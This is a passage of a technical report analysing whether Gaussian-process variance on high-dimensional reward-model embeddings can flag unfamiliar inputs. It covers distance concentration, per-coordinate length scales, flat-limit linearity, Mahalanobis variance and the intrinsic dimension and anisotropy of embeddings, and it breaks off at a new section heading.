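None of these benchmarks contains unfamiliar inputs, so a calculation is more informative about detection. The following calculation, original to this report, uses 200 training inputs with 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates, the Gaussian kernel, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. For a familiar input, the mean squared distance to the training set averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 90.5 across inputs.

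As before, ℓ = 1 makes every correlation underflow to zero, while ℓ = √4,096 = 64 gives familiar inputs a correlation of ρ = e⁻¹ = 0.368. Let ρ\* again be the correlation between a new input and the training inputs. For this many training points, the equal-correlation formula is close to its limit,

v = 1 − ρ\*² / ρ

which gives familiar inputs a variance of 0.63. Its standard deviation across them is about 0.008.

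Adding 0.5 to each of a familiar input's 4,096 coordinates increases the mean squared distance by 4,096 × 0.25 = 1,024, while adding 5 to a single coordinate increases it by only 25.

| Input | Mean squared distance | ρ\* | Variance | Rise, in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8,192 | 0.368 | 0.63 | – | – |
| 0.5 added to every coordinate | 9,216 | 0.325 | 0.71 | 10 | 1.00 |
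| 5 added to one coordinate | 8,217 | 0.367 | 0.63 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

The variance detects the first shift almost perfectly, although no single coordinate has moved far. It barely detects the second, even though a detector using only the affected coordinate would have an AUROC above 0.999.

A longer length scale would not change the order of the variances. At ℓ = 640, they are about 0.010 for familiar inputs and 0.013 after the shift in every coordinate. The distances produce the differences in variance, but the length scale determines whether a computer can represent those differences and whether they are large enough to use.

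Preference datasets are much larger than 200 comparisons, and with more data the small differences between correlations start to matter. Doumont and colleagues expand the Gaussian kernel for points on a sphere of radius 1, with ℓ = 1:

k(x, x′) = (1/e) · (1 + x·x′ + (x·x′)²/2 + (x·x′)³/6 + …)

Dividing the example's inputs by 64 puts them close to this sphere. The expansion then assigns 37% of the prior variance to a constant, 37% to a linear function and 26% to curved functions. Two hundred observations determine the constant but very little of a linear function with 4,096 slopes. With 62,000 observations, as in *RewardUQ*, most of the linear function is determined too, and the variance at familiar inputs falls to about 0.29. Adding 0.5 to every coordinate raises it to 0.38, an increase of about 11 standard deviations. Adding 5 to one coordinate still raises it by only 0.3 standard deviations,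 so the extra data lower the variance but don't reveal that shift.

### Spread-out and confined shifts

A shift of size s in m coordinates adds ms² to the squared distance, against a standard deviation of √(2d) among familiar inputs. Its visibility is therefore

ms² / √(2d)

If the shift affects every coordinate, m = d and this ratio grows like √d. A shift of 0.5 in each coordinate produces a ratio of 0.7 standard deviations at d = 16 and 11 at d = 4,096. If the number of affected coordinates stays fixed, the ratio shrinks like 1/√d. At d = 4,096, a single coordinate would have to move by about 13 to reach two standard deviations.

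Concentration helps detect shifts spread across many coordinates, because familiar inputs all lie at nearly the same distance from the training set and even a small proportional change in that distance stands out. When a shift is confined to a few coordinates, random variation in the thousands of unaffected ones swamps the change.

"Spread out" here is shorthand for a large total length. Adding 0.5 to all 4,096 coordinates moves the input by 32, while adding 5 to one coordinate moves it by 5. Adding 0.078 to every coordinate also moves it by 5, and is just as hard to detect as the single-coordinate change. Shifts across many coordinates are easier to detect because modest changes add up.

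Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) reached much the same conclusion about outlier detection, that concentration by itself isn't the main problem. In *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, a tutorial based on their survey of the field, they drew 100,000 normally distributed points and placed one outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate. After division by √d, where d is the dimension, distances between ordinary points settle around 1.41 as d grows, while distances to the outlier settle around 2.24. The two groups of distances separate completely because each concentrates around a different value.

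Irrelevant coordinates are a bigger problem. In a second simulation with 100 dimensions, Zimek and colleagues displaced the outlier in only some coordinates and drew the rest from the same distribution as the ordinary points. Each displaced coordinate adds 3 to the expected squared distance, which has a standard deviation of about 14 across ordinary points, so the other coordinates can easily mask a few displaced ones. They also warn that scores can rank outliers well and still be hard to interpret. Similarly, the Gaussian-process variance can have a high AUROC, which depends only on ranking, even when its level is hard to interpret.

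The converse theorem on concentration leads to a similar condition for familiar data. Durrant and Kabán show that distances between inputs keep varying in high dimensions if the combined contribution of shared factors grows at least as fast as the number of coordinates. A key cause of concentration in their models is an abundance of coordinates that contain only noise. In the simplest version, with one shared factor plus noise, suppose that only a fraction q of the coordinates carry the factor. Their formula then gives the squared distances a limiting relative variance of

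2 / (1 + 1/q)²

The standard deviation of the squared distances falls from 71% of their mean when every coordinate carries the factor to 13% when one in ten does and 1.4% when one in a hundred does. An input's neighbors are then a poor guide to the factor, even if the factor determines the reward. Durrant and Kabán also studied text documents and gene measurements, and their results suggest that concentration partly explains why some real datasets are harder to work with than others.

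Shared factors also change which shifts are detectable. If one standard normal factor affected all 4,096 coordinates, adding 0.5 to each would be the same as raising the factor by half a standard deviation, which is not unusual. But raising half the coordinates by 0.5 and lowering the other half by the same amount would still add about 1,024 to the squared distance from training inputs with a similar value of the factor. The sharp detection in the example therefore depends on familiar inputs varying little in the direction of the shift.

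### A length scale for each coordinate

The obvious remedy for a confined shift is to make the kernel more sensitive to the coordinates that matter. Automatic relevance determination gives coordinate j its own length scale ℓⱼ and replaces t²/ℓ² with

Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / ℓⱼ²

In the example, the shift lowers the typical correlation by 0.3% when the shifted coordinate has a length scale of 64, and by 39% when the length scale is shortened to 5. The correlation varies by only about 3% among familiar inputs, so the larger drop would be easy to see.

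It is hard to know which length scale to shorten. The marginal likelihood favors a short ℓⱼ where the training rewards change quickly along coordinate j, but it contains no information about which coordinates will be unusual in future inputs. If a coordinate has no effect on the training rewards, the fit tends to lengthen ℓⱼ, which hides a shift along that coordinate even more. Missing the shift is harmless if the coordinate never affects the reward, but a reward model's users would want a warning if the coordinate affects the reward only outside the training data.

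Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, show that the data may determine little about the length scales. The likelihood depends on the length scales only through the weighted distances between pairs of training inputs. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if the dimension d is larger than that, some changes to the length scales leave the likelihood exactly the same. At d = 4,096, this is certain with up to 91 training inputs. With more inputs, this is no longer guaranteed, but some changes to the length scales may still have almost no effect on the likelihood.

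Two length scales with the same likelihood can give a new input very different variances. Suppose one coordinate has the same value in every training input. Its length scale then has no effect on the training distances, so the likelihood is the same for ℓⱼ = 64 and ℓⱼ = 1. If a new input differs by 5 in that coordinate, its variance in the example is 0.63 with the longer length scale and almost exactly 1 with the shorter. Whether the model gives a warning therefore depends on the prior for ℓⱼ.

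Tang and colleagues often got better results with one shared length scale, even for functions that varied at different rates along different coordinates. Separate length scales did better when those differences were strongest. In a 388-dimensional task with three especially important coordinates, Hvarfner and colleagues found that the fitted length scales did not consistently single out those three after 250 steps. Separate length scales also work only along the coordinate axes. If a shift of total length 5 were spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, no single length scale would stand out as the one to shorten.

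### Projecting to fewer dimensions

Projection can reduce the noise from irrelevant directions if it keeps the relevant one. Projecting onto exactly the direction of the shift would raise the confined shift from 0.3 standard deviations to 5, but this requires knowing the direction in advance.

A random projection needs no such knowledge, and it works well for some purposes. *A New Look at Nearest Neighbours* analyzes nearest-neighbor classification after random projection and shows that the amount of data needed depends on a measure of the input set's complexity. This measure can be far smaller than the number of coordinates when the data lie in a linear subspace or on a smooth curved surface. However, the result applies to classifying inputs from that set, and an unfamiliar input may lie outside it.

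In the example, where the coordinates are independent, random projection makes detection worse. Reducing 4,096 dimensions to 256 keeps, on average, one sixteenth of a shift's squared length, while the standard deviation of the squared distances falls only to a quarter of its original value. Measured in standard deviations, every shift therefore shrinks by a factor of four, the spread-out one from 11 to about 3 and the confined one from 0.3 to 0.07. Keeping only the directions in which the training data vary most would instead remove any shift perpendicular to them.

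### The sparse landmark kernel

A kernel published in September 2026 is supposed to avoid concentration altogether. Noack, Alghalayini and Risser (2026), in *A General Kernel Framework for Non-CND Distance Measures*, designed it mainly for distances that ordinary kernels can't handle, such as distances along a curved surface. It treats every training input xᵢ as a landmark and replaces an input x with a vector φ(x), whose i-th entry depends on the distance t from x to xᵢ:

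bᵢ = a · exp(β − β / (1 − t²/r²)) if t < r, and 0 otherwise

The entry equals a at the landmark and falls smoothly to zero at the radius r, with β controlling the shape. A Gaussian kernel then compares the vectors:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² / 2ℓ²)

If r is small, most entries are zero. Noack and colleagues argue that most pairs of inputs then share no nonzero entries, so their similarity is small or exactly zero and only nearby inputs are strongly related. They conclude that the kernel does not suffer from distance concentration.

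The conclusion doesn't follow. As their own proof shows, when two vectors have no nonzero entries in common, the kernel equals

exp(−‖φ(x)‖² / 2ℓ²) · exp(−‖φ(x′)‖² / 2ℓ²)

This product is always positive and need not be small. An input beyond the reach of every landmark has φ(x) = 0, however far away it is. All such inputs have the same vector, so they are perfectly correlated under the kernel and have the same variance.

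The variance out of reach can even be lower than at the training inputs. Suppose no training input lies within another's radius and the bump height a equals ℓ. Each training input has a correlation of e^(−1/2) = 0.61 with every out-of-reach input, but only e^(−1) = 0.37 with another training input. With 200 training inputs and a noise variance of 0.1, the predictive variance is 0.09 at a training input and 0.01 at any input out of reach. A taller bump raises the out-of-reach variance, but more data can lower it again. If a = 3ℓ, it is 0.98 with 200 training inputs and 0.13 with 62,000, assuming they still don't reach one another.

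In the 4,096-dimensional example, the radius r is hard to set. Familiar inputs are typically 90.5 apart, and an input with 0.5 added to every coordinate is typically 96 from a training input. With r = 85, practically no new input is within r of a landmark, so familiar and shifted inputs get the same variance. With r = 93, a familiar input is within r of about 99% of the landmarks and the shifted one is within r of less than 1%, so the vectors distinguish them but are no longer sparse. Zimek and colleagues describe the same difficulty with fixed-radius searches, where a small change in the radius can decide whether the search returns nothing or everything. Adding 5 to one coordinate changes the typical distance by only 0.14, and no choice of radius gives that coordinate extra weight.

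The kernel performed well in the settings for which Noack and colleagues built it. On a dragon-shaped surface, its 95% intervals contained between 91% and 94% of the true values with 400 to 800 training points. On the same surface, replacing the bumps with raw distances gave similar predictions but less reliable intervals until there were about 650 training points. However, the test points came from the same surface as the training points, so these experiments measure calibration on familiar inputs. Noack and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel deliberately discards information about distances beyond the radius, and a warning of unfamiliar inputs needs that information.

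## The case that the real failure is variance that is too small

The third view, which builds on the second, is that a fitted Gaussian process in many dimensions tends to be overconfident. A longer length scale raises every correlation, and fitting won't necessarily stop at the length scale that best separates familiar inputs from new ones. If even distant inputs end up with correlations near 1, every observation counts as evidence about every input, and the variance falls far below its prior value in regions with no data.

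The scaled prior of Hvarfner and colleagues already tends toward small variance. At its median length scale, 4.1√d, two typical points in a unit cube have a correlation of 0.995. The correlation is only 0.14 at the prior's peak, but the distribution is very skewed toward longer length scales.

### Correlations close to one

The clearest example of a fit that ends up there comes from chemistry. Manzhos and Ihara (2022), in *The loss of the property of locality of the kernel*, modeled potential energy surfaces, which give a molecule's energy as a function of its atoms' positions. They scaled each coordinate to unit variance and used a Gaussian kernel with one length scale and no noise term. They tried a range of length scales and kept the one with the lowest error on a large test set.

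| Molecule | Dimensions | Kernel centers | Correlations at the best length scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 | 250 to 1,000 | As low as 0.2 to 0.4 for a minority of pairs |
| Formaldehyde | 6 | 500 to 2,000 | As low as 0.3 for a few pairs, and only with many centers |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 15 | 2,000 to 8,000 | Above 0.9 even for the farthest pairs, except in one case where most exceed 0.75 |

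The best length scales were about 3 to 4 for water and as high as 10 for formaldehyde. In 15 dimensions, two standardized points at the typical distance of √30 have a correlation of 0.9 when the length scale ℓ is about 12, or three times √d, but only 0.37 when ℓ = √d.

Manzhos and Ihara conclude that the kernel has lost its locality. Here, all correlations between different inputs approach one, and the kernel matrix becomes nearly constant. The same phrase could describe the first view, but the failure there is the opposite, because the correlations approach zero and the matrix becomes the identity.

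A second experiment supports their reading. They added a second Gaussian kernel, 1.5 times as wide, to each fit. With the fewest centers, this cut the test error for water from about 5 to 1 cm⁻¹ (a unit of energy in spectroscopy). For formaldehyde with 2,000 centers, the error fell from 4.6 to 1.7. For uranium hexafluoride, the error did not improve even when the second kernel was five times as wide, since a second width adds little when both kernels are nearly flat across the data.

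The three molecules differed in more than dimension, though. The energies for uranium hexafluoride reached only about 6,600 cm⁻¹, compared with 20,000 for water, so those data lie closer to the bottom of the energy surface, where it is probably smoother. The amount of data also mattered, since the best length scale for formaldehyde was shorter with 2,000 centers than with 500. The results show that long length scales work best for smooth functions with sparse data, and high dimension makes data sparse. They don't show whether reward is as smooth a function of an embedding.

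Manzhos and Ihara also did not measure predictive variance, and the correlations alone don't determine it. If every correlation were exactly 0.9, the equal-correlation formula would leave about a tenth of the prior variance. That is 0.1 if the prior variance is 1, but 1 if the fit raises the prior variance to 10. Near-perfect correlations therefore make the variance small relative to the prior, but that doesn't by itself make the model overconfident. Karvonen and Oates call a model overconfident when its predicted standard deviation is much smaller than its actual error.

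### Data in one corner

Karvonen and Oates show how a Gaussian kernel can produce this overconfidence. On the square [−2, 2]², they placed a grid of noiseless observations only in the corner [1, 2]², one sixteenth of the area, and set ℓ = 2. With the Matérn-1/2 and Matérn-3/2 kernels, the variance rose quickly outside the corner. With the Gaussian kernel, it was essentially zero throughout the neighboring square [0, 1]² and much smaller than the Matérn variances elsewhere. Adding observations inside the corner drove the Gaussian kernel's variance towards zero across the whole domain.

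The cause is the Gaussian kernel's extreme smoothness, which lets a function's values near any one point determine it everywhere. In one dimension, for n noiseless observations anywhere in an interval of length L, Karvonen and Oates prove that the variance throughout the interval is at most

2 · (√2 · L/ℓ)²ⁿ / n!

With L = 4 and ℓ = 2, this bound is 0.95 for 20 observations, which makes it nearly useless. For 30 observations, it is about 0.00001, even if they all lie in the last quarter of the interval.

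In d dimensions, the corresponding theorem requires the inputs to contain a full grid, with m values along each coordinate and so mᵈ points. If the domain fits in a cube of side L, the variance is at most

2d · (√2 · L/ℓ)²ᵐ / m!

Both bounds assume noiseless observations. Another theorem allows any amount of noise and requires only that the inputs eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in some open region, however small. The variance then tends to zero on every bounded region, but the theorem gives no rate.

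Noise makes a large practical difference, and Karvonen and Oates themselves consider the Gaussian kernel far less dangerous when observations are noisy. Suppose a Gaussian process has a Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ = 10 and prior variance 1, and is fitted to three observations on a line, at 1, 1.5 and 2.

| Noise variance | Variance at 1.25, among the data | Variance at −2, far outside |
|---|---|---|
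| 0 | 0.0000000004 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.139 |

Without noise, three observations remove more than 99.9% of the variance at the distant input, −2. The variance there is still about 700,000 times the variance at 1.25, so a detector that only ranks inputs would work perfectly. But a method that lowers rewards in proportion to their standard deviation would barely lower them at either point. With noise, the input at −2 keeps 14% of its prior variance.

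Re-estimating the length scale as data accumulate doesn't solve the problem. A shorter ℓ slows the fall in variance, but the bound applies to the whole domain. If the fit shortens ℓ just enough that the bound falls at the moderate rate typical of a Matérn kernel, the variance still falls at least that fast everywhere, including where there are no data. With a Matérn kernel, the variance at a point falls that fast only if observations accumulate around it. Rescaling the prior variance has the same limitation, because it multiplies the variance by the same factor everywhere. A length scale that varies across the domain could restore the contrast between regions with and without data, but it would make the model more complicated.

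For Matérn kernels, Karvonen and Oates prove a bound in the other direction. If the nearest observation to an input is at a distance δ of at most 1, the variance there is at least

C · δ²ᵛ

where ν is the number in the kernel's name, such as 1/2 or 3/2. The constant C does not depend on the noise or on where the observations are, so no amount of data elsewhere can drive the variance to zero. However, C does depend on the kernel and the dimension, and it may be tiny. A long length scale also lowers the Matérn variance. One noiseless observation a tenth of a length scale away leaves a Matérn-1/2 process with 18% of its prior variance.

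Their second objection to the Gaussian kernel is numerical. A variance close to zero means the kernel matrix is almost impossible to invert accurately. With ℓ = 2, inverting the matrix for just eight evenly spaced points on the unit interval exceeded the limits of double precision. Preference data don't have this problem because each comparison has an effective noise variance of at least 4, which keeps the condition number (the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest) below about 15,500 for 62,000 comparisons.

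### From a few dimensions to thousands

These theorems fix the dimension and let the amount of data grow, whereas a reward model has thousands of dimensions and a limited dataset. Even a grid with two values per coordinate has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ points in 4,096 dimensions, or about 10¹²³³. The theorem that allows noise doesn't require a grid, but it doesn't establish how much data would be enough.

Karvonen and Oates prove an exception that is more relevant to finite datasets. If all the inputs lie on a set where some polynomial equals zero, such as a hyperplane or a sphere, then the variance at any input off that set stays above a fixed positive value, however many observations there are. A quadratic polynomial in 4,096 variables has about 8.4 million coefficients, far more than the 62,000 inputs in a typical preference dataset, so some nonzero quadratic equals zero at all of those inputs. The data therefore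 provide no information about whether the reward includes a multiple of that quadratic. The corner result depends on ruling out every such polynomial, which 62,000 inputs are too few to do.

The variance that remains off the set may still be small. If the training inputs lie on a hyperplane through the origin, the argument in their proof gives an input x at height h above it a variance of at least

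(h²/ℓ²) · exp(−‖x‖²/ℓ²)

With ℓ = 64, ‖x‖ = 64 and h = 5, that is only 0.002. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 puts the training inputs on a sphere, but it puts new inputs on the same sphere, so the exception doesn't help.

The corner result is more plausible if the data have a low intrinsic dimension. If familiar embeddings varied along only five directions, a grid with four values in each would need 1,024 points. An unfamiliar input beyond the usual range along those directions could then have a very low variance, while one that moved in some other direction would keep more of its prior variance.

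So the fixed-dimension theorems give a good reason to prefer Matérn kernels, but they can't show that a Gaussian process on 4,096-dimensional embeddings is overconfident. Two other lines of theory are closer to that setting, and both lead to nearly linear models. One lets the length scale grow while the data stay fixed, and the other lets the dimension and the amount of data grow together.

### Why distance kernels become nearly linear

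When ℓ is much longer than the distances in the data, a Gaussian kernel is almost flat and its Taylor series needs only a few terms. Let the prior variance grow with the length scale, as aℓ² for some constant a. The kernel is then

aℓ² · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²) = aℓ² − a(‖x‖² + ‖x′‖²)/2 + a x·x′ + …

where the remaining terms shrink like 1/ℓ². The first term gives an enormous prior variance to a constant function, and the data soon determine that constant. The terms in ‖x‖² and ‖x′‖² then have no effect on predictions, because each depends on only one of the two inputs. What remains is a x·x′, the kernel of linear regression.

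Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues prove this in *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) for any fixed dataset, and for both the predictive mean and variance. With the Gaussian kernel, quadratic terms enter only if the prior variance grows at least as fast as ℓ⁴. The Matérn-3/2 kernel also has a linear limit, but Matérn-1/2 leads to a spline, a flexible curve or surface built from the distances. The paper also sketches an extension to yes-or-no observations, which resemble preference comparisons.

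As the lengthscale ℓ increases, the size of the posterior variance depends on whether the prior variance also grows. If the prior variance stays at 1, the linear term fades and the process can represent only a constant. The posterior variance then approaches that of a simple average, about σ²/n. For 62,000 comparisons with a noise variance of 4, that is about 0.00006 at every input, familiar or not, which is the clearest case of the third view, that the variance is too small.

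Barthelmé and colleagues also find that the length scale that predicts best can, in theory, be extremely long. Standard software may miss such solutions because the kernel matrix becomes too hard to invert, or because programmers add a small noise term to make it invertible. The finding fits the long length scales in the chemistry experiments. However, the linear approximation is least accurate far from the data, where its predictions keep growing with distance while those of the original Gaussian process return to the prior mean.

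In high dimensions, near-linearity doesn't require such an extreme length scale. El Karoui (2010), in *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices*, studied kernels that depend on ‖x − x′‖²/d, which amounts to making ℓ proportional to √d. As the dimension and the number of inputs grow in proportion, the kernel matrix approaches the sum of

- a constant matrix,
- a multiple of the matrix of dot products xᵢ·xⱼ,
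- a multiple of the identity matrix, and
- corrections that depend on how far each input's length is from average.

The proof is a Taylor expansion around the typical squared distance, which works because all the distances concentrate there. The hard part is showing that small errors across the matrix's many entries don't add up to a large one, which El Karoui does.

For standard normal inputs and a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = c√d, the theorem divides a prior variance of 1 as follows.

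| ℓ/√d | Constant | Linear | Specific to each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.908 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 0.779 | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 0.099 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.00005 |

The last column is the multiple of the identity. It corresponds to the curved functions that the kernel allows, which behave like independent noise at each input when there is this little data. Observations at other inputs can't reduce this part of the variance, so at ℓ = √d about 26% of the prior variance remains at every familiar input. The variance can be tiny everywhere only if the length scale is several times √d.

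The fits for uranium hexafluoride were in that range, and their typical correlations were similar to the constant share in the row for 3. The earlier example with 62,000 observations in 4,096 dimensions shows how this affects a warning. At ℓ = √d, familiar inputs had a variance of 0.29, and adding 0.5 to every coordinate raised it to 0.38. At three times that length scale, these variances are about 0.013 and 0.017. The variance of the shifted inputs is still about 12 standard deviations above the familiar average, so detection is as good as before. But both variances are now less than 2% of the prior variance, and their difference is too small to change a reward noticeably.

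El Karoui's result requires each input to be a linear transformation of independent random numbers, with no direction whose variance grows with the dimension. Such inputs lie near a sphere and are almost perpendicular to one another, and El Karoui warns that real datasets may not have this geometry. For example, tight clusters would leave some pairs of inputs much closer than the rest, and a model using the kernel could then fit curved functions within each cluster. The theorem also describes only the correlations among training inputs, so it doesn't cover new inputs from a different distribution.

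### How much a linear kernel loses in practice

If distance kernels are nearly linear in high dimensions, replacing them with a linear kernel should barely hurt performance. The optimization experiments by Doumont and colleagues partly support this. On the 180-dimensional DNA task and the largest robot task, with 1,000 observations each, their linear kernel on a sphere gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of a Gaussian kernel with the scaled prior. Adding polynomial terms up to the fifth order barely changed the results.

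In prediction, however, the Gaussian kernel usually had a lower error than the linear ones when Doumont and colleagues trained on 400 points spread evenly over the space and tested on 100 others. So it was learning some curvature, even from a few hundred observations. One possible reason is that it had a separate length scale for each coordinate and could depend mainly on the few that mattered, which lowers the effective dimension.

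The advantage disappeared when Doumont and colleagues trained on 400 points chosen during a search and predicted the next 100. They suggest that a search tends to choose points close together, where a linear approximation is good enough. Success in optimization is therefore weak evidence that a function is linear across the whole space. It is even weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, which may lie far from anything the search would visit.

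### The variance as a Mahalanobis distance

A linear kernel has a variance that can be written out in full. Suppose the reward is a constant plus u·x, where each weight in u has prior variance b and the constant has an unlimited prior variance. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the n training inputs. The predictive variance is then

v(x) = σ²/n + (σ²/n) · (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ), with λ = σ²/(nb)

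Without λ, the expression (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) would be the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x is from the mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. The λ term regularizes it so that directions with almost no spread don't produce enormous values. For comparisons, x is the difference between two embeddings and the constant cancels, so the same kind of distance is measured from zero. A Bayesian linear head on a reward model also computes this variance.

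A displacement z along a direction in which the training inputs have variance τ² adds

(σ²/n) · z² / (τ² + λ)

More data shrink this term towards zero if the training inputs vary a lot in that direction, but if they don't vary at all, it stays at bz², the full prior variance, however much data there is. Plain distance doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of direction.

This can expose a shift that plain distance misses. In one example, there are 62,000 observations in 4,096 dimensions, with b = 1/4,096 and a noise variance of 4. One coordinate has the same value in every training input, and the others are standard normal. Adding 5 to an ordinary coordinate raises the predictive variance by about 0.3 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.58. Adding 5 to the constant coordinate raises it by about 1.2, for an AUROC of 0.81. If the noise variance were 0.1, the second shift would raise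 the predictive variance by nearly 40 standard deviations. The advantage therefore depends on having enough data, relative to the noise, to learn about the ordinary coordinates.

The variance of a linear kernel also has no upper limit. It grows with distance from the center, which is a defect in optimization but useful for warning of unfamiliar inputs. Doumont and colleagues' mapping onto a sphere limits this growth because it sends very distant inputs in any direction to nearly the same point. The variance there can still be high, since few training inputs are near that point.

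The Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and covariance of the training data, so it can miss gaps between clusters. Suppose familiar responses form two tight clusters, at −3 and +3 along some direction, and a new response falls at 0. The new response lies at the mean, so a linear kernel gives it the lowest variance. A Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 and one observation in each cluster gives it 0.9998 of the prior variance. As a distance kernel becomes more nearly linear, it loses this ability to detect gaps.

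Unusual combinations can escape detection too. For example, suppose three features are each +1 or −1, their product is always +1 in the training data, and the four possible combinations are equally common. Each feature then averages zero, and no two are correlated. An input with all three at −1 breaks the pattern but has the same Mahalanobis distance as every training input. A linear kernel would detect a broken correlation between two features, but this pattern involves all three at once.

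## Whether learned embeddings keep unfamiliar inputs apart

Most of the calculations so far assumed independent coordinates with equal variance, but a trained network's activations depend on one another. If familiar embeddings vary in only a few directions, their distances concentrate far less than the number of coordinates suggests, and the main premise of the first view fails. But training can also give unfamiliar inputs the same embeddings as familiar ones, and then no length scale can separate them.

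### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of directions in which it actually varies. Researchers usually estimate it from the distances between near neighbors. If points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number of points within a distance r of any one of them grows as rᵈ. A point's second-nearest neighbor is therefore typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as its nearest. This ratio is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0002 in 4,096. An estimator called TWO-NN uses these ratios to estimate d.

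A maximum-likelihood estimator uses more neighbors. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it with k = 20 to the hidden states of models solving school mathematics problems:

d̂ = [ (1 / N(k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(r_k(i) / r_j(i)) ]⁻¹

Here N is the number of hidden states, r_j(i) is the distance from state i to its j-th nearest neighbor, and j runs from 1 to k − 1.

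By these measures, language models' activations vary in few directions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of each layer in six models from three families, with vectors of 768 to 2,048 numbers. The TWO-NN estimate peaks at about 19 to 22 in all six, or 1% to 3% of the vector length. The maximum-likelihood estimate agrees in every layer except the first. In GPT-2, the estimate falls toward the final layer, where a reward head usually takes its input. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values of about 5 to 38 for open-weight models with vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers, on both artificial and real datasets. Its estimates for the last layer of GPT-2 Large range from about 16 to 22.

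Estimates like these are too low when the true dimension is high, because a limited sample contains no very close neighbors. For standard normal points in 4,096 dimensions, the formula above would give about 300 with 1,500 points and about 400 with 62,000. Both figures are far below 4,096, but they are still many times the values measured for language models, so independent coordinates can't explain those values.

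A small signal in a lot of noise can't easily explain the low estimates either. Noise in thousands of other coordinates would add nearly the same amount to every squared distance, which would push the ratios toward 1 and raise the estimate. If the noise contributed as much as the signal to the squared distances between neighbors, a true dimension of 20 would be estimated as about 40.

The table shows how the difference affects a Gaussian kernel. Both columns are calculated with 62,000 standard normal training points and a length scale of √d.

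| | 20 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance | 6.3 | 90.5 |
| Distance to the nearest training point | 2.8 | 87 |
| Correlation at the typical distance | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with the nearest training point | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Rise in mean squared distance after a move of 5 in one direction | 4.0 standard deviations | 0.3 standard deviations |

In 20 dimensions, the kernel still distinguishes nearby points from distant ones, and even a shift confined to a few directions is noticeable. If reward-model embeddings resemble these activations, distance concentration is a much smaller problem than the embeddings' number of coordinates suggests.

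There are two reasons to be cautious about these estimates. They mostly describe activations at individual tokens, where similar contexts supply many close neighbors, whereas a reward model uses one vector for a whole response. They also describe ordinary text, and may not hold for unusual text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated the tokens of each prompt as a cloud of points. The cloud's intrinsic dimension rose when they shuffled the tokens, and a linear classifier could distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones using the dimension's values across layers. So at least some unusual inputs differ geometrically from ordinary ones.

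### Vectors in a narrow cone

Embeddings of unrelated texts often point in nearly the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it in two ways. The first is the mean cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The second is the length of the average vector divided by the vectors' average length, which is close to 1 if the vectors share a dominant direction. For vectors of length 1, the expected cosine similarity of a random pair is the square of the second measure.

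The size of the effect varies widely between models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives a mean cosine of about 0.99 for averaged embeddings from BERT, an early language model, and 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a small model with a different architecture. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) found 0.3 to 0.5 for SBERT, a model trained to make cosine similarity match meaning. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six large models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's were about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest.

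Anisotropy matters most when a system rescales its embeddings to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2(1 − cosine), so a high cosine means a short distance. With GPyTorch's default length scale of 0.693, a Gaussian kernel then gives these correlations:

| Mean cosine | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 0.014 | 0.9998 |

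A default that makes every correlation 0 on standardized coordinates therefore makes nearly every correlation 1 on strongly anisotropic embeddings. The variance is then too small everywhere, which is the failure the third view describes.

Subtracting the mean embedding before the rescaling prevents a component that all embeddings share from shortening distances. The shared component cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another, so it affects distances only through the rescaling. *Kronecker Embeddings* subtracts the mean before computing its cosines. Another remedy is to take the length scale from the data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) starts it at the average distance between training embeddings, which gives a typical pair a correlation of 0.61 under a Gaussian kernel, whatever the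 scale of the embeddings.

Rounding can erase small differences between embeddings, though. Language models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds a cosine of 0.9999 to exactly 1. A program that computed distances from such cosines would place every embedding at the same point.

A high mean cosine also doesn't determine how much distances concentrate. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) contrasts it with IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread across dimensions. Evenness is what matters for concentration. If normally distributed embeddings have variances λ₁, λ₂, … along their principal directions, the relative spread of their squared distances is √(2/d_eff), where

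d_eff = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

d_eff equals d when the variances are equal, which gives the earlier formula, but it can be very small when the variances are very unequal, and then the distances hardly concentrate.

### A few very large coordinates

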